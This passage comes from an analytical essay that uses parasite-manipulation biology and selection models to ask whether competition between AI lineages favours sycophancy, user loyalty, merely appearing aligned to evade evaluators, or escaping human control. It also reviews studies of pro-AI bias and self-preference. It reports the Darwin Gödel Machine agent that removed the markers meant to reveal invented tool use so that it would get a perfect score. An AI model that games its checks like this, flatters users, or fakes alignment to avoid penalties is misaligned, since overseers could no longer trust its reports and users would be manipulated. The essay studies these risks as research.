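and *r* is the average relatedness between parasites in the same host, from 0 for strangers to 1 for members of a clone. A lone parasite should give up at most half of its reproduction, and nothing at all if the baseline *p*₀ is as large as the efficiency *b*. Four unrelated parasites should each give up at most a fifth. Four members of a clone should each give up as much as half, because the others that benefit carry the same genes.

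A brain worm of the genus *Dicrocoelium* is an extreme case. One worm attaches to an ant's brain, and the ant then clings to the tip of a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat it. The worm in the brain dies, while the others in the ant's body infect the sheep. All the worms in the ant are probably clones of one another, though as of 2009 this had not been confirmed genetically.

Competition for food lowers the expected effort further in most of Vickery and Poulin's models. With no baseline transmission, five parasites in a host that can support ten should each put half as much effort into manipulation as they would without competition. But if manipulation takes a fixed proportion of whatever competition leaves, competition doesn't change the best effort.

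Parasites that share a host can also benefit from opposite host behaviours. *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* (Hafer, 2016) reviews cases that ended in compromise, in one parasite's dominance, or in suppression. For example, one worm makes small crustaceans swim higher in the water, where birds can catch them. A single-celled parasite of the same species passes from mother to offspring, and would die if a bird ate its host. Crustaceans that carry both parasites stay at about the same depth as those that carry only the single-celled one.

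When worms of different ages share a host, the older ones usually prevail. *When parasites disagree* describes an experiment in which copepods carried one tapeworm that was ready to leave and one or two that were not. Even two young worms had no detectable effect on the copepod's behaviour, although a young worm has a large effect when alone. In *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* (Hafer and Milinski, 2016), a roundworm that was ready to leave completely cancelled the effects of younger worms, including those of another species. A habit that strongly changes behaviour on its own may therefore have no effect when a stronger influence is present.

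### Why gut bacteria may not manipulate us

Free riding is central to a dispute about gut bacteria. Alcock, Maley and Aktipis (2014) argue in *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* that selection favors gut microbes that change what we eat. They might do this by causing cravings for the foods they grow on, or by making us feel bad until we eat those foods.

*Why does the microbiome affect behaviour?* (Johnson and Foster, 2018) argues that bacteria are unlikely, in most cases, to evolve to manipulate their host's behaviour. A bacterium that uses resources to influence its host grows more slowly than its neighbours. If the host becomes more sociable and spreads its bacteria to other people, the neighbours spread too. If the host eats more of a certain food, every strain that lives on that food benefits, and those strains are the manipulator's closest competitors.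 Even a slightly slower growth rate should eventually eliminate the manipulator, because bacteria go through so many generations within one host's lifetime.

*Relationship between the gut microbiome and behaviour* (Johnson, 2018), a doctoral thesis that sets out the argument at greater length, identifies two conditions under which manipulation could still evolve. Either the manipulator has few competitors, or it spends too few generations in the host for a free rider to take over. *Salmonella* Typhimurium may qualify. It appears to keep its host eating by suppressing the loss of appetite that normally accompanies an infection. It stays in the gut only briefly, it can dominate the gut during that time, and infections with several strains at once are rare.

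Lewin-Epstein, Aharonov and Hadany (2017), in *Microbes can help explain the evolution of host altruism*, reached a more favourable conclusion about manipulation. In their model, microbes that make a host help others can spread, because the host receiving help may have just caught the same microbes. But the model assumes that each host carries only one type of microbe, and Johnson objects that this removes the competition within the host that should eliminate manipulators. This is a good objection, and it applies more widely. Before accepting that selection favours a manipulative trait, we should look for a variant that gets the trait's benefit without its disadvantages.

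Johnson and Foster do not deny that gut bacteria affect behaviour. In *Selection and transmission of the gut microbiome alone can shift mammalian behavior*, Suzuki, Akbuğa-Schön and colleagues (2025) report that gut bacteria can have this effect and that it can respond to selection. Their result does not show whether selection in nature favours the effect. Many effects could be by-products of chemicals that bacteria release as waste. Others could be what Johnson calls local manipulation, in which a strain changes its immediate surroundings in the gut and gets most of the benefit itself.

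### A microbe that rewards its host

Lewin-Epstein, Jaques and colleagues simulated a case in which the competitor does not share the benefit (*Evolutionary modeling suggests that addictions may be driven by competition-induced microbiome dysbiosis*, 2023). The host's behaviour is a number that starts at 0.5 and drifts between 0 and 1. One microbial strain grows best when the behaviour is at 0, and its competitor grows best at 1. The first strain releases a rewarding substance when its population is growing and an unpleasant one when it is shrinking. The reward makes the host's behaviour keep moving in the same direction, and the discomfort makes it turn back. Both effects get stronger as the first strain becomes more common.

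This rule is enough to steer the host. The strain needs no information about what the host is doing, since its own growth shows whether the latest change in behaviour was good for it. The rule can win even if it puts the strain at a considerable disadvantage, as long as the disadvantage is smaller than the advantage the strain gains over its competitor. In one set of runs, the greatest possible advantage was 0.1, so the strain was not expected to succeed if the disadvantage was any larger. As the strain becomes more common, it can also influence the host more, which helps it grow further.

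The two strains in this version need opposite host behaviours, so the competitor does not benefit from the chemicals the other strain makes. A mutant that also grew best at 0, but spent no resources on the chemicals, would be much harder to outcompete. The simulation therefore shows that the obstacle Johnson and Foster describe is much weaker when a change in the host's behaviour helps one competitor and harms the other, but it does not refute their argument.

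Lewin-Epstein and colleagues then gave the host many strains, each with its own preferred behaviour, and simulated the beginning and end of an addiction. At the start, strains that benefited from the new behaviour were about as common as those that were disadvantaged by it, so the microbes could speed up the addiction or slow it down. By the time the host tried to stop, the strains that benefited had multiplied, and in most cases they slowed the withdrawal. Hosts with fewer strains took longer to recover. Because the simulated host was deliberately simple, these results show that such a feedback loop is possible, but not that it explains human addiction.

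### How well the theory predicts real parasites

Hafer‐Hahmann tested the theory against 1,635 observations from the 207 studies in the 2026 meta-analysis, covering 82 kinds of parasite and 80 kinds of host. Mature parasites increased their hosts' exposure to predators by an average of 0.72 standard deviations (95% interval 0.35 to 1.09). If the measurements follow a bell curve, the average host of a mature parasite was more exposed than about three quarters of uninfected animals. Immature parasites had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations (95% interval −0.32 to 0.44).

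The ecological predictions did much worse. Hafer‐Hahmann tested whether the strength of manipulation depended on the host's size, lifespan and place in the food chain, the parasite's adult size, its position in the host's body, the habitat, or the type of animal it had to reach next. None of these had a clear effect. A few seemed to help explain the differences slightly, but not after she removed outliers. Manipulation looked strongest in parasites that have to get into birds, but biologists have studied those especially closely, perhaps because they are so dramatic.

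This does not refute the theory. Average figures for a species are a poor guide to how many predators live in a particular pond, and the pressure from predators may change over time. Hafer‐Hahmann cites one study that compared populations directly and found a tendency towards weaker manipulation of small crustaceans where fish were more plentiful, as the argument about baseline transmission predicts. But one such tendency is weak support for a theory that is over thirty years old.

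There are also reasons to be cautious about the average effects. Small, imprecise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. Mature parasites also appeared to have a larger effect in animals that caught them in the wild (0.85) than in animals that researchers infected (0.47), though the statistical evidence for this difference was inconclusive. One possible reason is that bold animals are more likely to get infected in the first place. Only 34 of the papers measured vulnerability to predators directly rather than inferring it from behaviour, but their results were in a similar range, averaging 1.04 for mature parasites.

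For AI, the theory should therefore serve as a list of questions, not a forecast. Its arithmetic of gains and losses is hard to dispute, but it needs numbers that biologists mostly lack and chatbot researchers lack too. The best-supported pattern is that the effects appear when the parasite can benefit from them. A comparable clue in AI would be a habit that gets stronger when it affects copying, such as extra warmth when a user mentions cancelling a subscription. A developer could have designed that, so timing alone would not show that selection produced it.

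### Would people deploy the model anyway?

These conditions apply to chatbots only by analogy. The nearest equivalent of baseline transmission is the chance that people would choose, keep and copy a model if it only did its job. A coding model that reliably fixes bugs has a high baseline, so flattery would add little to its spread and might make its code worse. A companion chatbot much like a dozen others has a lower baseline, so even a small increase in users' attachment could decide whether it survives.

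A model can have a high baseline without serving its users well. For example, a mediocre chatbot that is the default on every office computer has less to gain from manipulation than a rival that people must seek out.

The baseline also depends on which choice we look at. An office may be certain to use some chatbot but undecided between two of them. A company with two candidate versions that have the same test scores might be equally likely to release either one. The baseline for each candidate is then 50%, however useful both are, and in the invented example above, manipulation raised success by 35% at that baseline. This is probably the most important qualification to the idea that usefulness makes manipulation unnecessary. Usefulness removes the advantage of manipulation only where it decides which model gets copied. Where several models are about equally good, something else decides,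 and that could be a clearer style or a lower price as easily as flattery.

### What would manipulation cost a model?

A parasite uses energy to manipulate its host, but a chatbot needs almost no extra computing to add a compliment to its answer. How heavily flattery is penalised depends more on what else the developer measures. A model that tells a programmer that broken code is fine fails an automated test, but there may be no such test for a model that tells a novelist that a dull chapter is gripping. Selection should therefore favour flattery more in areas where the developer relies on people's reactions alone.

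Loss of trust is another possible penalty, but only if users discover the flattery and hold it against the model. With a penalty of 1%, the break-even baseline in the invented example rose to 98%, and with no penalty, any gain would be enough. So habits with little or no penalty deserve attention even in models that people would use anyway.

Poulin's prediction that parasites with little time left will manipulate more is harder to apply to chatbots than some of his others. Companies replace chatbots quickly, but this doesn't necessarily favor habits that work fast, because a chatbot's habits can persist after it is replaced, whereas a worm that dies without offspring passes nothing on.

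### Which users are dead ends?

More use helps a habit spread only if the use affects what the developer copies. Suppose a chatbot keeps a lonely subscriber talking every night, but the company never trains on those conversations and earns nothing extra from them. The habit takes up the subscriber's time, but the extra use doesn't lead the company to copy it more.

Some kinds of attention make a habit less likely to spread. If a chatbot pleads with people not to leave, a few may stay, but a journalist or a member of the company's safety staff may also notice, and the company may train the habit away. Subtler versions avoid that risk. As with the isopods, though, a crude habit could still spread if it wins over more of the people whose choices count than it loses through exposure. An investigator would need to know whose reactions affect the training data or the release decision, because total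 hours of use don't show this.

### Praise for AI and loyalty to one model

A chatbot could increase its own use by making people more enthusiastic about AI in general or more loyal to that chatbot. General enthusiasm also helps its rivals. Suppose five lineages of models have equal shares of a market, and one praises AI so effectively that 100 more people start using chatbots. If the new users split evenly, each lineage gains 20. But if the praise also annoys 30 of that lineage's existing users so much that they stop using AI, it ends up with 10 fewer users, while each rival has 20 more. If the lineage instead built loyalty that kept only 40 users who would otherwise have left, and still drove away 30 others, it would end up 10 users better off.

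Selection between lineages should favour loyalty in this example, even though praise for AI brings in two and a half times as many people. The result depends on market share and on how many users leave because of the praise. A lineage with 80% of the market would gain 80 of the 100 new users and come out 50 ahead, so a dominant company has less reason to fear free riders. If nobody leaves, the lineage gains as many users as each of its rivals, and competition between them neither favours praising AI nor removes it. A general bias in favour of AI, if researchers find one in chatbots, could then persist as a by-product of the text the models learned from.

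Johnson and Foster's scepticism about manipulation by gut bacteria is a reason to doubt that competition produces AI that promotes AI, because enthusiasm for AI resembles a chemical that makes the host more sociable and so spreads all of its bacteria. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that competition produces AI that people find hard to leave. Loyalty to one chatbot resembles local manipulation, where most of the benefit stays with the strain that causes it.

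Free riding should not be an obstacle among copies of the same model, which resemble the genetically identical worms in the ant. A habit that wastes computing in one conversation can still spread if it brings the user back to any other copy. If rival models pick up the habit too, the original lineage loses its advantage, but the habit keeps spreading.

The 2023 simulation suggests how loyalty could grow without being planned. Each microbe rewarded the host or not depending on the microbe's own growth. A chatbot's habit of responding warmly has no comparable measure of its own growth, but a developer who trains on return visits supplies one. In the simulation, a wider variety of microbes helped the host recover. People who use several chatbots, or who discuss their plans with friends, may also be harder to steer, though we can't infer that from a model of gut bacteria.

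### Dependence without manipulation

Hosts can come to need a symbiont that never evolved to make itself necessary. Johnson's example is the wasp *Asobara tabida*, which can no longer develop eggs normally without *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that is often a parasite of insects. A company that reorganises its accounts department around a chatbot may also find it hard to go back. The reorganisation could be a sensible decision or an expensive mistake, but either could happen without the chatbot influencing anyone's judgment.

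Johnson also proposes a way to recognise by-products. If a bacterium makes a chemical because it helps the bacterium grow, the advantage should appear in a dish as well as in a gut, but if the chemical helps only by changing the host, the advantage should disappear in the dish. Researchers could similarly test a chatbot that ends its answers by offering to do more. They could first check whether the offers raise its scores on automated tests, where no user is present. If they do, the habit may have spread for that reason, and any effect on users could be incidental. If the offers help only when people read them, researchers could then ask those people whether they had already got what they came for.

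## Calculate what a selection process favours

A habit that gets a chatbot used slightly more could become dominant at the next release or take decades to do so, depending largely on how usage influences the models developers build next. The Price equation gives the change in a trait over one round of selection, whatever the reason for the trait's success. To predict which traits will succeed, we also need a model of what people reward. Lo and Zhao have built one for the case where helping people slows an AI lineage's own growth.

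### The Price equation

The equation is named after the geneticist George Price. It splits the change in the average level of a trait into two parts:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the amount of the trait a variant has, *w* is the variant's fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a variant and its copies, and E is the average over all variants. In words, the change in the trait's average equals the effect of unequal copying plus the effect of copies differing from their originals.

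*Price's equation made clear* calls these two parts selection and transmission, and counts as transmission everything that does not come from changes in frequency. If a company trains each new version to flatter less, that change counts as transmission. Harris (2026) argues in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that transmission could matter far more for AI than for organisms. An AI system that designs its own successor may make it very different from itself, so average fitness won't necessarily rise.

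*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the equation to lineages of whole trained models, provided that parents are chosen in proportion to fitness. It does not apply the equation to gradient descent within a single training run.

The next two examples use invented numbers. In the first, a company has four equally common variants of a chatbot, and each successor is exactly as sycophantic as the variant it comes from.

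| Variant | Sycophancy | Relative use | Next share if use sets the shares | Next share if the company releases only the most used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 24.6% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 1.02 | 25.1% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 1.03 | 25.4% | 100% |
| D | 3 | 1.01 | 24.9% | 0% |

Average sycophancy starts at 1.5. If use sets the next round's shares, average sycophancy rises by the covariance between sycophancy and use (0.005) divided by average use (1.015), which is about 0.005. If the company releases only variant C, average sycophancy rises by 0.5, about a hundred times as much.

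Neither rule favours the most flattering variant, because use peaks at a sycophancy of 2. Without new variants, C eventually dominates under both rules, but if use sets the shares, it takes 63 rounds for C to make up more than half of the population.

Now suppose the company also trains every successor to be 0.01 less sycophantic. When use sets the shares, this training outweighs the selection, and average sycophancy falls by about 0.005 per round. But the training offsets very little of the selection when the company releases only the winner, and sycophancy still rises by 0.49.

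The covariance does not show that sycophancy caused the extra use. People may have used variant C more because it was faster than the others. If so, the equation would still give the correct rise in sycophancy, but the company would be wrong to conclude that its users like flattery.

### Why winner-take-all releases act faster

As a second example, suppose a variant has 1% of all use and gets 2% more use per round than its rivals. If use sets the next round's shares, the ratio of its share to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.02 each round. To reach half of all use, the ratio has to grow from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes log 99 / log 1.02, or about 232 rounds. At one round every three months, that is 58 years. If a company instead measures use correctly and releases only the winner, the variant passes half in one round.

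Winner-take-all releases act faster because the size of the lead doesn't matter. A variant that leads by 0.1% gets the whole next round, just as it would with a 50% lead. Farmers use a milder version called truncation selection, in which only animals or plants above some threshold breed. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* describes how all individuals above the threshold have the same chance of leaving offspring, however far above it they are.

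Selecting so strongly uses up variation. In the breeding simulations of *Evolutionary computing to assemble standing genetic diversity and achieve long‐term genetic gain*, truncation selection had exhausted all genetic diversity by generation 100 in every scenario. With a population of two, diversity ran out before the population could improve much. Once all variants are identical, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, so selection has no further effect. A company can avoid this by training new candidates for each release, so the limit is probably less serious for AI than for cattle.

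Training also changes a model's behaviour directly, without waiting for one variant to displace another. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, simulate a population in which only one member in 10,000 has the best behaviour after the environment changes. They count the generations needed to remove 99% of the growth lost to poor behaviour:

| How the population adapts | Average generations |
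|---|---|
| Well-adapted members multiply, and nobody changes | 145 |
| The others also learn, and pass on what they learn | 22 |
| They also try one new variant per generation | 6.2 |
| They try ten and keep the best | 3.9 |

Much of the delay in the slowest case occurs because a rare variant must become common before it can change the average much, which Lo and Zhao call a "seed penalty". Most of the gain in speed comes from learning and from trying even one variant, while choosing the best of ten adds less.

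Speed helps only if the company measures the right thing. Lo and Zhao prove that when the evaluator's target is wrong, trying more variants brings a lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its scores improve. They give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers meant to reveal invented tool use. In the model, lineages that already behave well can eventually displace the misdirected one, because real outcomes still affect which lineages reproduce. This takes longer when the wrong target is closer to the right one, because a slightly misdirected lineage has only a slight disadvantage.

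### Noise and few rounds

Companies measure use imperfectly. Suppose one candidate is truly used 2% more than another, and the measurement of each has a standard error of 2%. A company that keeps only the candidate with the higher measured use will then pick the less used one about one time in four. If the more used candidate is one point more sycophantic, this winner-take-all selection still raises average sycophancy by about 0.26 points in expectation, compared with 0.005 points if each candidate's share were proportional to its use.

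When shares change gradually, luck matters most at the start. Lo and Zhao show that, in their coevolution model, a variant's relative advantage grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. If a variant has a 2% advantage and random swings of 10% per round, it is still behind its rival about a third of the time after four rounds, but only about 2% of the time after 100.

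Chatbots have had few rounds of release so far. If each new model were equally likely to be more or less flattering than the last, flattery would increase three times in a row by chance one time in eight. A rise in flattery over a few public releases is therefore weak evidence of selection.

### When selection favours helping people at a cost

Lo and Zhao ask when selection favours AI lineages that help people even though helping slows their own growth. Their unit is an "instance", a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a model. Instances in a lineage inherit the same policy, the probability *f* that an instance acts in an aligned way. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment.

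An aligned instance uses a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more instances. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* successors and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*).

In each generation, there is a probability *p* of a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a failure of shared weights or hardware. Unless people help, each instance then leaves only the *A* successors that the lineage can restore by itself.

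People support an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. This *s* is the targeting accuracy. It is 1 if people always support the right instances and ½ if they support instances at random. Support adds *H* successors after a shock and *mB* in a normal generation, so *B* is the reward as a share of normal output. The average numbers of successors are:

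| | Shock | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *sH* + *A* | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

Selection favours the value of *f* with the highest average logarithm of growth. The logarithm matters because growth compounds. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything ends up with nothing, even though its average growth was high.

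The difference between an aligned instance's chance of support and a self-directed one's is *r* = 2*s* − 1. In a normal generation, alignment gains an instance *rB* of extra reward and loses it *c*. If *rB* is at least *c*, aligned instances do no worse in normal generations and better after a shock, so selection favours full alignment. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, with targeting in place of relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, helping a relative can spread if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the helper's loss.

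For example, if helping reduces an instance's output by 10% and people target their support with 90% accuracy, *r* is 0.8 and a reward of 12.5% is enough. At 60% accuracy, *r* is only 0.2, and the reward has to be 50%. If people support instances at random, no reward is large enough.

### The case without rewards

Selection can favour some alignment even if people give no rewards in normal times and only restore instances after a shock. The favoured share is then

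*f\** = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/*r*,

with 0 and 1 as its limits. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second is subtracted because some of people's help goes to self-directed instances that never paid for it. The third is subtracted because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of people.

Suppose shocks hit 2% of generations, helping carries a 10% penalty, people are 90% accurate, and lineages cannot restore themselves. The insurance term is 0.02/0.1 = 0.20, and the leakage term is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.1225. The favoured aligned share is the difference, about 7.8%. It would be 20% if people were perfectly accurate, and zero if their accuracy were about 85.5% or lower.

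A little self-sufficiency has the same effect as poor targeting. In this example, alignment disappears once lineages can restore just over 6% as much as people can. Lo and Zhao also let lineages invest in their own repair. Selection then favours putting all resources into whichever use gives more protection, so an improvement in self-repair can make alignment drop suddenly to zero. Growth can also weaken alignment if a fixed amount of human help has to cover a growing number of instances that can partly restore themselves.

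There are two reasons not to take the 7.8% too literally. The first is that the selection behind it is very weak. A lineage with this share grows only about 0.2% faster per generation than a fully self-directed one. By Lo and Zhao's formula, it would need at least 2,270 generations on average to catch up from a starting ratio of 1:99. Even at four generations a year, that is more than 500 years.

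The other reason is that the result requires instances to act independently, so that some are aligned when a shock comes and others are not. Copies of one chatbot share their weights and may all act alike. Lo and Zhao show that in that case selection favours either full alignment or none, and with the numbers above it favours none.

Ordinary rewards make a much bigger difference. In the same example with independent instances, a 5% reward raises the favoured share from 7.8% to about 21%, and a 10% reward raises it to about 89%. For commercial chatbots, what people reward from day to day is probably a better guide to what selection favours than what they would rescue after a disaster.

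### Why shared benefits are not enough

An AI lineage that makes people richer would help AI as a whole spread, because richer people can pay for more AI, but this would not help that lineage compete with its rivals. Suppose an aligned lineage grows by a factor of 0.9 per generation while its rival grows by a factor of 1. If shared prosperity doubles both factors, they become 1.8 and 2, and the aligned lineage still shrinks by a tenth relative to its rival in every generation.

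The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. It divides fitness by average fitness, so anything that multiplies every lineage's fitness equally cancels out. This is why random support never favours alignment in Lo and Zhao's model. The self-directed lineages free-ride, as some parasites do. Selection can favour alignment only if people direct at least some of their support to the lineages that helped them.

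This result applies only to help that puts the lineage at a disadvantage. Much of what a chatbot does for people brings in money directly. A model that fixes bugs attracts paying programmers, so selection can favour it without anyone trying to reward good behaviour. But a model can be at a disadvantage if, for example, it tells a user that a business plan will fail when praise would have earned a better rating. Here *c* could be the approval or use that the model loses by being candid. If that loss is 2% and targeting is 90% accurate, a reward of 2.5% for candid answers is enough to favour them.

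### Why careful targeting is a public good

Telling good AI from bad takes effort, but everyone benefits from the improvement in AI that results. Lo and Zhao model one type of person who makes this effort when choosing which AI to support, and another who chooses at random. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful type always does worse and eventually disappears. The share of aligned AI that selection favours then also falls to zero.

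Careful people can persist if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and there are already enough of them. In the example without rewards, selection favours some alignment only if overall accuracy exceeds 0.855. If everyone else chooses at random, careful people would have to make up more than 71% of the population to exceed that accuracy, even if they never made a mistake. With fewer careful people there is no alignment, so they get nothing in return for their effort. Once there are enough, more targeting produces more alignment, which makes targeting more worthwhile.

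In the model, people inherit their type, and it spreads through differences in population growth. That process is far too slow to describe how people use chatbots, but the incentive problem doesn't depend on inheritance. A user who spends ten minutes checking an answer before rating it gives up all of that time alone, while everyone who uses the next version shares the benefit. A large buyer that checks models for its own staff keeps more of the benefit, so it has more reason to be careful than a single user.

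### When penalties favour appearances

People can also penalise models that seem self-directed, for instance by refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such penalties. Self-directed models accept the risk of a penalty. Compliant models help people, display models only appear to help, and escape models spread through channels that people do not control. In the example below, compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of self-directed and compliant models, but never catch display or escape models. The table gives growth relative to that of a self-directed model without penalties.

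| Growth lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Genuinely compliant models are the most successful type only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-directed models do best. Above it, display models do best, because evaluators never punish them but wrongly punish a tenth of compliant models.

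The upper limit comes from combining strong penalties with poor evaluation. If evaluators never punished compliant models by mistake, compliance would beat display at any penalty strong enough to deter self-direction. The limit also depends on the assumption that display always works. If evaluators caught display models just 10% of the time, as often as they wrongly accuse compliant ones, compliance would always beat display in this example, because compliance is the smaller handicap.

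But the assumption about costs may be too optimistic, because sounding helpful is often easier for a chatbot than being helpful. If display cost only 5% and was never caught, it would outgrow compliance at every penalty. So before strengthening penalties, it makes sense to check how often evaluators punish good models and how often they miss bad ones that look good.

Alignment that depends on penalties may also disappear once the penalties end. In Lo and Zhao's example, people then support AI at random, and helping people reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% each generation. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 generations.

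### Is self-directed AI harmful?

Selection may preserve some alignment but too little to protect people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If the benefit and the harm per instance are equal and the effects have no upper limit, at least half of AI activity must be aligned for people to keep thriving, far more than the 7.8% in the earlier example.

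They also drew 400,000 sets of values from ranges they chose for illustration. Without rewards, selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4% of the sets. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real values, but they again suggest that rewards matter a great deal.

In this part of the model, AI that depends completely on people for restoration cannot drive them to extinction, because it declines when they do. AI that can grow without people has no such limit, and small chance differences can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations that started identically, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of cases.

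The model assumes that self-directed activity is harmful, but "self-directed" only means that an instance uses its resources to make more instances. A company that spends its revenue on extra servers does something similar, and its customers may welcome the faster service. The claim of harm therefore needs separate evidence. The results about which behaviour selection favours don't depend on this assumption, because they come only from the effects on AI growth.

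### Adding persuasion to the model

Lo and Zhao treat targeting accuracy as something people have, and their AI lineages cannot change it by persuading anyone. But their formula for *s* shows where manipulation would enter. Let *s*₀ be the probability that people support an instance they have judged to be aligned, and let *ε* be the probability that they misjudge an instance. Then

*s* = *s*₀(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *s*₀)*ε*.

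Manipulation that makes people worse judges raises the error rate *ε* and so lowers *s*. In the example without rewards, if *s*₀ = 0.95 and the error rate is 5%, *s* is 0.905 and selection favours an aligned share of about 8.5%. If persuasion raises the error rate to 11%, *s* falls to 0.851 and the favoured share is zero.

The formula assumes that people misjudge both kinds of instance equally often, but flattery would more likely raise support for the instances that flatter. If people reward an aligned instance with probability *a* and a self-directed one with probability *b*, then in normal generations aligned instances do at least as well as self-directed ones when (*a* − *b*)*B* is at least *c*. With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 10%, a reward *B* of 12.5% is enough. If flattery raises *b* to 0.5, the reward has to be 25%. If it raises *b* to 0.9, people reward both kinds equally often,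 and no reward is enough.

Competition between lineages should favour flattery that raises one lineage's own *b* over manipulation that lowers *s* for every lineage, just as it should favour loyalty to one chatbot over praise for AI in general.

A real chatbot can also be useful and flattering in the same answer, whereas an instance in Lo and Zhao's model is either aligned or self-directed. Harris models capability and deception as separate traits that both add to fitness. If fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of leaving a copy that keeps reproducing unchanged, selection drives both traits to the highest levels they can reach. This is because fitness is a sum, and if each part can vary freely, the sum is largest when every part is at its maximum.

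Usefulness and flattery may be less independent where flattery makes the work worse, as it might in coding. Elsewhere, a model's usefulness does not protect users from selection for flattery, because both traits can help the same model get selected.

Harris concludes that basing reproduction on objective tests could remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, though models might still exploit flaws in the tests. Where people's reactions decide what gets copied, the quantities to estimate are *a* and *b*. A company could have experts judge which answers in a sample were helpful, then compare how often users approved of the helpful and unhelpful ones. A smaller difference means weaker selection for helping people when helping otherwise puts a system at a disadvantage.

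## Look for traits that raise a model's own use

Selection can spread a trait only if some models have more of it than others. Deployment-raising traits are heritable features of a model that lead people to use, keep, recommend or copy it more, whether or not this benefits those people. Researchers have found several candidates since 2024, and they would benefit different parties. Praising AI in general would help every company that sells it, favouring one company would help that company, and pleading with users not to leave would help whichever app they are using. Most of the studies measured the trait without checking whether it increased the model's use.

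### Advice that favours AI

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) put 100 questions to 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The questions asked for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas, and none mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list of fields of study or startup ideas included it, but only 41% of the investment lists did. Individual models included AI in 57% to 86% of their lists.

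This may be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list. The questions also asked for the best options right now, a wording that seems to make models recommend AI more often. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore also tested estimates that they could check. From US government records they took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. When the team swapped the titles within matched pairs and left every other detail alone, the AI title raised the estimate by about 10%. The AI jobs in those pairs really paid only 2.7% more. (The whole title changed each time, so some of the effect may come from words other than "AI".)

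The team also asked the models how many degrees and certificates particular college programmes had awarded. Relative to the true figures, the models' estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models erred in AI's favour in both the salary and degree tests.

Models don't favour machines in every setting, though. For *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models in mid-2024 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. Every model trusted the human more on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. But when the team then showed the models ten predictions from each and asked them to bet on either the human or the algorithm, the models leaned towards the algorithm. When the task was to predict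 students' performance, they bet on the algorithm 70% of the time, although the human had the better record in half of the trials.

Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with newer models from the same companies. The average gap in trust had almost disappeared, and the models mostly bet on whichever predictor had the better record, with only a slight lean towards the algorithm. So "pro-AI bias" depends heavily on how researchers test for it and can change within 18 months, which means it shouldn't be treated as a single stable trait that carries over from one model to the next.

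### A shared taste for AI-written text

People increasingly let AI systems choose things for them, so the systems' preferences matter. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024) tested whether models prefer text written by a model. In the final version of the study, five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film, and saw each pair in both orders. For products, each model picked GPT-4's description in 77% to 95% of trials. Human judges picked it in only 36%, which suggests that the models' preference wasn't simply due to GPT-4 writing better descriptions.

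The same five models had written the AI descriptions, so *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing. Models picked their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how attractive each writer's text was to everyone and how much each chooser liked AI text generally. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. The analysis would almost certainly have found a preference of five points, but could easily have missed one of two points.

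In an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, four models did show a large preference for their own text, about 15 points. But the models were answering questions using passages that they or other models had written. As Żatuchin points out, a model's own passage repeats what the model would answer without it, so the model might choose the passage because the two agree.

Preferring AI-written text does little to increase a model's own use. If an AI shopping assistant prefers product descriptions written by GPT-4, shops have a reason to write them with GPT-4, but no new reason to use that assistant. The benefit goes to the model that wrote the text, and some models write much more appealing text than others. Competition between lineages should therefore do little to favour this preference, as with general praise for AI.

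### Favouring one's own name

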